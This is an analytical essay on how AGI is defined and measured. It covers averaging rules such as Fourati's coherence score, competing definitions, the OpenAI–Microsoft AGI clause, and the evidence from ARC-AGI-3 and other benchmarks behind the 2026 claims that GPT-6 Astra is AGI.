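Even if testers agreed on a pass mark, they could disagree about whether workarounds should count. A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and don't treat them as a substitute for the missing ability. They argue that rereading is inefficient and ultimately fails on tasks that require days or weeks of context. DeepMind's protocol tests the whole system, regardless of mechanism, so a workaround that succeeds could earn credit. So the same system might be rated as having no long-term memory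 under one scheme and adequate long-term memory under the other.

### Penalising gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which decision theorists call compensability. The proposed alternative is the generalised mean, a family of averages that treat weaknesses more or less harshly. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

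*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, replaces it.

Suppose one system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and another scores 75 in all ten.

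| Rule | *p* | Calculation for the uneven system | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | (9 × 90 + 10)/10 | 82 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) | 72 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 10/(9/90 + 1/10) | 50 | 75 |
| Minimum | towards −∞ | the lowest score | 10 | 75 |

The uneven system scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other three. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid relying on a single value. The resulting coherence score is about 70 for the uneven system and 75 for the even one.

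Here are the results for the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. (Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the current figure.)

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's coherence score is low largely because it scores zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% in that domain and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its coherence score would be about 55%, more than twice GPT-5's.

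The result also depends on how Fourati handles the zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, and its coherence score from 24% to about 36%. Fourati suggests thinking of the replacement as the smallest competence a test can detect. On a 200-item test, one right answer adds 0.5% to the score, so a replacement near 1% seems much more realistic than a millionth.

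Low but nonzero scores cause a similar problem. Fourati applied the method to 17 benchmark results Google had published for four models. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a coherence score of 67%. GPT-5.1 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arithmetic mean (58.2% to 56.5%) but below it by harmonic mean (about 11% to 17%).

The largest contribution to that reversal comes from a set of mathematics contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. The harmonic mean depends on ratios, so Claude's score counts as 60% better. This 0.6-point gap affects the result more than the 33-point gap on a screen-understanding test, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. A measure meant to expose serious weaknesses can therefore rank systems by tiny differences on a test that both systems fail.

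Fourati supports the coherence score by comparing it with results on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its coherence score of 7%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a reasoning test depends on how hard the designers made it. ARC Prize could have halved GPT-5's score by choosing harder puzzles, without the model's abilities being any less coherent.

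The better argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, a poor working memory can limit reasoning, even in someone good at logic. But if a system's working memory limits its reasoning, its reasoning score should already be lower, and a harsh mean then penalises the same weakness again. If the system reasons well despite a poor working memory, it compensates somehow, at least on those tests. Fourati could reply that real tasks combine abilities in ways that targeted tests are designed to avoid. This is plausible, but then only results from real tasks can show how harsh the mean should be.

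### Other things to measure

All of these rules assume that a set of ability scores is the right starting point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several schools of thought, some of which would reject this assumption.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. If two systems both reached the 80th percentile at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. DeepMind's profile covers some of this under learning, but learning is only one of its ten faculties, while Chollet considers it the essence of intelligence. A weakness of his approach is that ARC might measure only a knack for one kind of puzzle. His defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and easy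 for people, so a system that can't solve them has a real gap in its abilities.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "most economically valuable work". These definitions measure something that affects people's lives, but they mix ability with cost. A company might replace a translator with a system that translates worse but costs a hundredth as much. Hendrycks and colleagues also object to profit as a criterion, because the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

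Economic definitions that sound almost the same can lead to very different forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

Finally, some researchers think AGI isn't a suitable target for measurement. In their view, people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities are valuable and worth building. Aguilera Briones compares the term with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art. Calling something art is partly a way of praising it, so people who agree on every fact about a painting can still disagree about whether it is art. Someone who holds this view could still find a cognitive profile useful, but would see no reason to add a verdict on whether the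 system is AGI.

### One claim, several verdicts

To show how much the definition of AGI matters, Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Current" means systems discussed between 2023 and 2025, and the evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025. Those systems are now out of date, but the pattern of verdicts is still useful.

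| What counts as AGI | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Better performance than people on a set of tasks | Yes, if one accepts the claimant's choice of tasks |
| Ability to replace workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| A sufficient level on DeepMind's 2023 grid | No: "Emerging", below "Competent" |
| Parity with a well-educated adult in all ten CHC domains | No: large gaps, especially in long-term memory |
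| Efficient learning of new skills | No: the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% |
| No definition is suitable | Refuses to answer yes or no |

The first and fourth rows can both use a well-educated adult as the standard, but one requires the system to beat this adult at many things, while the other requires it to at least equal the adult at everything tested. The claim sounds convincing partly because it mentions the adult without specifying the comparison.

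Aguilera Briones also rates the definitions themselves as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies if a system must set its own goals, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether its threshold stays the same over time. None of the definitions is rated high on all five.

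Nobody has independently tested this scheme. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings, and acknowledges that other raters might disagree with them. The CHC approach's "high" rating for having a test whose outcome people would agree on looks doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to differ.

The criteria are still a useful checklist for DeepMind's 2026 protocol. The protocol names the faculties in advance and specifies the reference population, so a developer can't choose favourable tasks after seeing the results. But it has no pass mark, so two laboratories could agree on every percentile in a profile and still disagree on whether the system is AGI.

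### Who may certify an AGI?

Whoever applies the definition may also have a large financial interest in the answer. Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to public reporting summarised by Aguilera Briones, the original 2019 terms left that decision to OpenAI. A history of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison also covers a reported definition that tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

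Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and the companies would continue to share revenue. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to end those terms by declaring AGI early.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement intended to simplify the partnership. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030, regardless of how the technology develops. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

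Aguilera Briones more cautiously notes that the public terms don't specify whether the panel keeps any function. The panel probably has nothing left to do, since the licence and payments no longer depend on its decision. Microsoft presented the new terms as a way to gain flexibility and certainty. The public materials don't indicate that the companies judged the AGI condition unworkable, so the change isn't evidence that a panel would have been unable to reach a verdict.

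A panel with a cognitive profile would still have needed a pass mark, and the right one depends on what the verdict is for. If a verdict triggers safety measures, declaring AGI a year too early may do much less harm than declaring it a year too late. If it ends a company's exclusive rights, a false positive could cost billions. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes definitions that trigger protection, which can tolerate false positives, from definitions that settle a public claim, which can't.

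The independent audit in DeepMind's protocol would make the percentiles more trustworthy, but an auditor who only confirms them doesn't decide whether they are high enough for AGI. A laboratory that set the pass mark for its own system would still control the verdict. For this reason, Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

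Governments have a similar problem if they regulate AI using definitions written abroad. Aguilera Briones cites an index of 19 Latin American countries that together receive about 1.1% of global AI investment but produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output. These countries have little influence over the definitions that laboratories and standards bodies adopt. They could still use shared definitions, which make results comparable across borders, but they would need enough expertise to dispute a definition or refuse a revision. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest in this conclusion, which is part of the author's wider research programme.

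### Does a profile predict real work?

For many purposes, whether a system is AGI matters less than what it can do at work. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect a system's cognitive profile to be related to its performance at work, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate this. For instance, a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects. Besides creativity, they describe three other things that the taxonomy doesn't cover and that people would need to evaluate.

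DeepMind would record speed separately from its ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the total score. A system with GPT-5's 3 out of 10 points for speed and full marks for everything else would score 93%. It would fall short of their definition of AGI only because it was slow, but it could still have a perfect profile on DeepMind's faculties.

A cognitive profile also leaves out a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Two bookkeepers could have identical cognitive profiles even though one always asks before making an unusual payment and the other doesn't. Burnell and colleagues mention willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as propensities that affect how safe and reliable a system is.

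The last is how well a system does the job someone wants it to do. Burnell and colleagues consider it absolutely critical to test systems on important workflows before deployment, and they see cognitive tests as a way to explain the failures. They point to two projects from 2025 that test systems on paid work.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. GPT-5's work won or tied in about 39% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at about 48%.

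In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Both sets of results date from autumn 2025, and newer models have scored considerably higher on GDPval.

GPT-5 scored 57% on the CHC domains, 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. These percentages aren't on a common scale, and the researchers didn't all use the same settings for the model. But they show that an employer can't use a single total to predict how much of a job a system will complete. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly say that their CHC-based score isn't a direct predictor of automation.

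The full profile may be more informative. The freelance projects typically took people longer than the GDPval tasks and more often required work with images, video or three-dimensional models. GPT-5 scored only 4 out of 10 for visual processing and 0 for long-term memory storage, so its profile fits the much lower score. However, such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the results. A better test would be to predict, before the projects are run, which ones each of several systems would fail based on its profile.

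The same kind of study could help settle how harshly to penalise gaps. Researchers could profile 40 systems, give them all the same bookkeeping and animation projects, and find the value of *p* that best predicts how many projects each system completes. If the arithmetic mean predicted best, that would suggest strengths make up for weaknesses in that kind of work, whereas a better fit from a rule close to the minimum would suggest they don't. The best *p* might differ between bookkeeping and animation, in which case no single value would suit a general score.

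Newer systems tend to be better at most things, so almost any rule would predict fairly well across 40 systems of different ages. The most informative comparisons would be between systems with similar averages but very different gaps, such as a system that scores 82 throughout and the one with nine scores of 90 and a single 10.

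## What does the evidence show about the AGI claims of 2026?

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the AGI claims of September 2026, has outperformed people on one carefully designed test, in which players work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Nobody seems to have published its percentile on any of the ten faculties in DeepMind's protocol, so by that protocol's standards the claims go well beyond the evidence. The people who made the claims didn't propose another test.

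### What Huang and Brockman claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler) quotes a report from the press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company isn't officially calling Astra AGI.

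The AGI Society quotes a stronger statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links it to an interview that Brockman recorded before the launch. The transcript, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, doesn't contain those words. In it, Brockman expects that the previous model, Astra or the next one will "cross most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a prediction about people's opinions, so testing it would require surveying people on what they think an AGI must be able to do.

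On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second such declaration of the year. Sims recalls in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that Huang's first declaration pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI already existed at the time of the first declaration, Astra can't have brought it about in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the term.

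Huang also has an interest in the answer. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. His interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from outside Nvidia and OpenAI.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

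Many people can do some of the tasks Roytburg lists, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Others require expertise, such as writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases or translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Three require exceptional talent: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

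Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection seems right. A system may skip two tasks, but three are prize-worthy, so it would have to complete at least one that almost no human could. Failing this test therefore wouldn't show that a system is less capable than ordinary people. Forrester also complains that Marcus helped write a different definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, and then shifted the debate to these tasks.

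Around the time of Astra's launch, Marcus commented that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (the comment is reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). This was not a test result, as he was hoping to see Astra attempt them. Some later evidence is relevant. Astra learns new games quickly, and OpenAI used it to formalise a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. But one type of game and one proof aren't enough, because the tasks call for almost any video game and for arbitrary proofs.

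Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a much lower bar. He told Information Age he was confident that testers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Humanity's First Exam later collected failures of this kind from leading models. But an occasional slip on an easy question doesn't show that an ability is missing. To refute an AGI claim in this way, testers would need to find a type of easy task on which the system consistently does worse than people.

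### What ARC-AGI-3 demands

The best independent evidence comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and patrols. A new player must discover by trial that the patrols move, predict where they will go, and plan a route around them.

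ARC Prize divides the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests into four components: exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. In DeepMind's terms, these draw on learning, reasoning, executive functions and problem solving together, so ARC-AGI-3 isn't a targeted test. A failure therefore doesn't show which ability a system lacks, though a system that wins must have enough of every ability the game requires. Winning is still little evidence of abilities the games don't need, such as understanding speech or inferring what another person believes.

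Astra solved many of the games by writing itself notes in a shorthand it had invented. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Others recorded the player's position and direction, or which point on the screen operated which control. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

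The scores come from the benchmark's semi-private games, but developers can train on similar public ones. A high score is therefore strong evidence that Astra can solve new games of this type, and weaker evidence that it would do as well on a type of problem nobody had prepared it for.

### Fewer actions than the median player

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launching ARC-AGI-3, without selecting them for experience or skill with puzzles. The human baseline for each game level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The number of actions measures how much experience of the game a player needs before solving it.

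Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, because a system might need far more exploration than a person to solve a game. Programs that search by brute force still need far more, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

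The 96% is the share of levels on which Astra beat the median player, not its percentile rank among players. A player who needs slightly fewer actions than the median on every level beats the median on 100% of levels but might be only at the 55th percentile. Astra used about half as many actions as the median, so it probably ranks much higher than that, but how much higher depends on how widely people's results vary. If the median is 60 actions and Astra needs 29, it could be ahead of everyone or behind a quarter of the players.

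Like METR's human times, the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish, which makes it harder to beat. Suppose ten people try a level. Six finish, in 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 actions, and four give up. The median of the six is 65, so a system that takes 75 actions does worse than the baseline, even though it did better than six of the ten people. Including the people who didn't finish would therefore leave Astra's 96% unchanged or raise it.

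The number of actions doesn't reflect how much thinking went into each. A system could consider a thousand possible sequences before making one move, and ARC Prize would count one action. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a player learns from each move, but it doesn't measure speed or cost. Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

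### 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to write down anything it needs to remember. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

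The scores depend heavily on which harness Astra uses. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
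| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Raising the reasoning setting from none to maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter. The adapter with no extra reasoning also scores 34 points higher than the Standard harness at maximum reasoning, a comparison highlighted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

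This works like a targeted test, because the model and the games stay the same while how much the model must rely on its notes changes. Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, so many of its failures with the Standard harness probably happened because it lost track of what it had learned, not because it couldn't understand the games. ARC Prize changed two features together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

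The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference in harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that Sol had also benefited from preserved reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. If these features had tripled Sol's 7.8%, it would have scored about 23%, still far below Astra. The harness therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement from Sol to Astra, though it does explain the gap between Astra's two scores.

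### Was it the model or the system?

DeepMind's protocol tests whole systems, so it would support using the 99.9% figure. It tests them whole partly because developers often keep the workings of the parts private. That reason applies here, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

The human baseline is another argument for the adapter. A person who works out that a patrol turns left at every wall still knows it on the next move. The participants had no scratch pad, but they didn't need one to remember their last thought. A model on the Standard harness is more like a player who forgets the reasoning behind each move and has to rely on written notes, and a person might do badly under those conditions too.

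ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same simple interface, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This is a sensible requirement for a system that should adapt to unfamiliar conditions, but ARC Prize didn't impose it on people.

Testing a whole system makes it harder to tell which part produced the result. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. They can't be fairly compared with the results of the participants, who had no code interpreter.

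A verdict also applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested. If a company decides that Astra with OpenAI's adapter is good enough to replace an analyst, then runs the model in a different harness, its results may be closer to those of the system that scored 62.7%. Anyone who says that Astra is AGI should therefore specify the harness.

A weaker model may have gained even more. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, report a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. They were testing their own product, and their result is comparable to Astra's only if they also used hidden games. The third-place winner in the first milestone round of ARC Prize's 2026 competition found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard results (ARC Prize, 2026).

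More elaborate harnesses don't always help. Tufa Labs, which won the same round, found that hand-crafted tools made its model worse and that it did better when left to improvise. The third-place entry could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had all the extra machinery switched off. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says that many of the detailed instructions OpenAI staff wrote for earlier models now reduce Astra's performance. A tester who gave every model the same elaborate harness could therefore penalise the better ones.

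Brockman agrees with DeepMind about mechanisms. His interviewer suggested that an AGI might need to learn continuously, rather than write things down and read them later. Brockman called this distinction a detail and said that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can do this within a game. It doesn't show whether Astra can learn a job over several months, a task for which Hendrycks and colleagues expect workarounds like note-taking to fail.

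### How far the published results go

On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with many proposed tests of AGI. It starts from the position that no empirical test is generally accepted. The earliest test it lists is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others involve robots, employment and scientific discovery.

Here are the main results for Astra, sorted by how far they get through DeepMind's three stages.

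| Evidence | Who produced it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Video of Astra formatting a contract and building a 3D game | OpenAI | A demonstration, without a score |
| 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench | OpenAI | Scores without a human comparison |
| 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI | A score on mostly unpublished problems |
| 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Scores on hidden games |
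| Fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels | ARC Prize | A comparison with people, under partly matched conditions |
| Percentile on each of the ten faculties | Nobody, apparently | The cognitive profile |

Most of the scores come from OpenAI, which sells the model. The opening summary of its launch post presents ARC-AGI-3 as saturated and gives only the higher score. Readers have to go to ARC Prize's own report for the lower one, 62.7%. The post also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls Astra the best model his organisation has tested. His opinion is independent, but it appears in a developer's advertisement.

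The FrontierMath score is impressive, but a mathematician's interpretation of it is not a human baseline. Almost everyone would score close to zero on such problems, so Astra would probably outperform nearly all adults in any reasonable sample. It would then rank very high on one kind of problem solving, but the test doesn't measure attention or social cognition. The Society also lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which is a poor measure of Astra's knowledge because the model may have looked up some answers.

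The Society's table has no Astra results for the imitation game or for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. The entry for both is "Prior GPT evidence". It may be reasonable to assume that Astra can do what earlier models could, but a newer model can be worse at some tasks, so the assumption needs checking.

The AGI Society itself warns that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra. For example, an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The same warning applies to evidence from Astra's predecessors. Otherwise, a developer could claim AGI by combining the results of ten models that are each good at one faculty.

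ARC Prize says Astra's performance represents meaningful progress, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

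OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents the new models as a standard for professional work. Professional work is closer than puzzle games to the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but the published figures mostly compare the model with other models.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 5.2 points higher than the first Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 60% on the 113, full marks on the other nine would raise its score by about 3 points, so the exclusion could account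 for about half of Astra's lead, but not all of it.

OpenAI also reports a measure of reliability. On AA-AnalystAgent, where a model has to answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. It got each of the other questions right at most four times out of five, so its average accuracy was between 62.5% and 92.5%. An employer would want to know where in that range it lies, and how often a human analyst gets the same questions right five times in a row.

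The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA tests directly for one of the failures that a bar exam can miss. Work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, which could mean 80% against 35% or 8% against 3.5%. A law firm would need to know the actual rates and how often its own lawyers pass.
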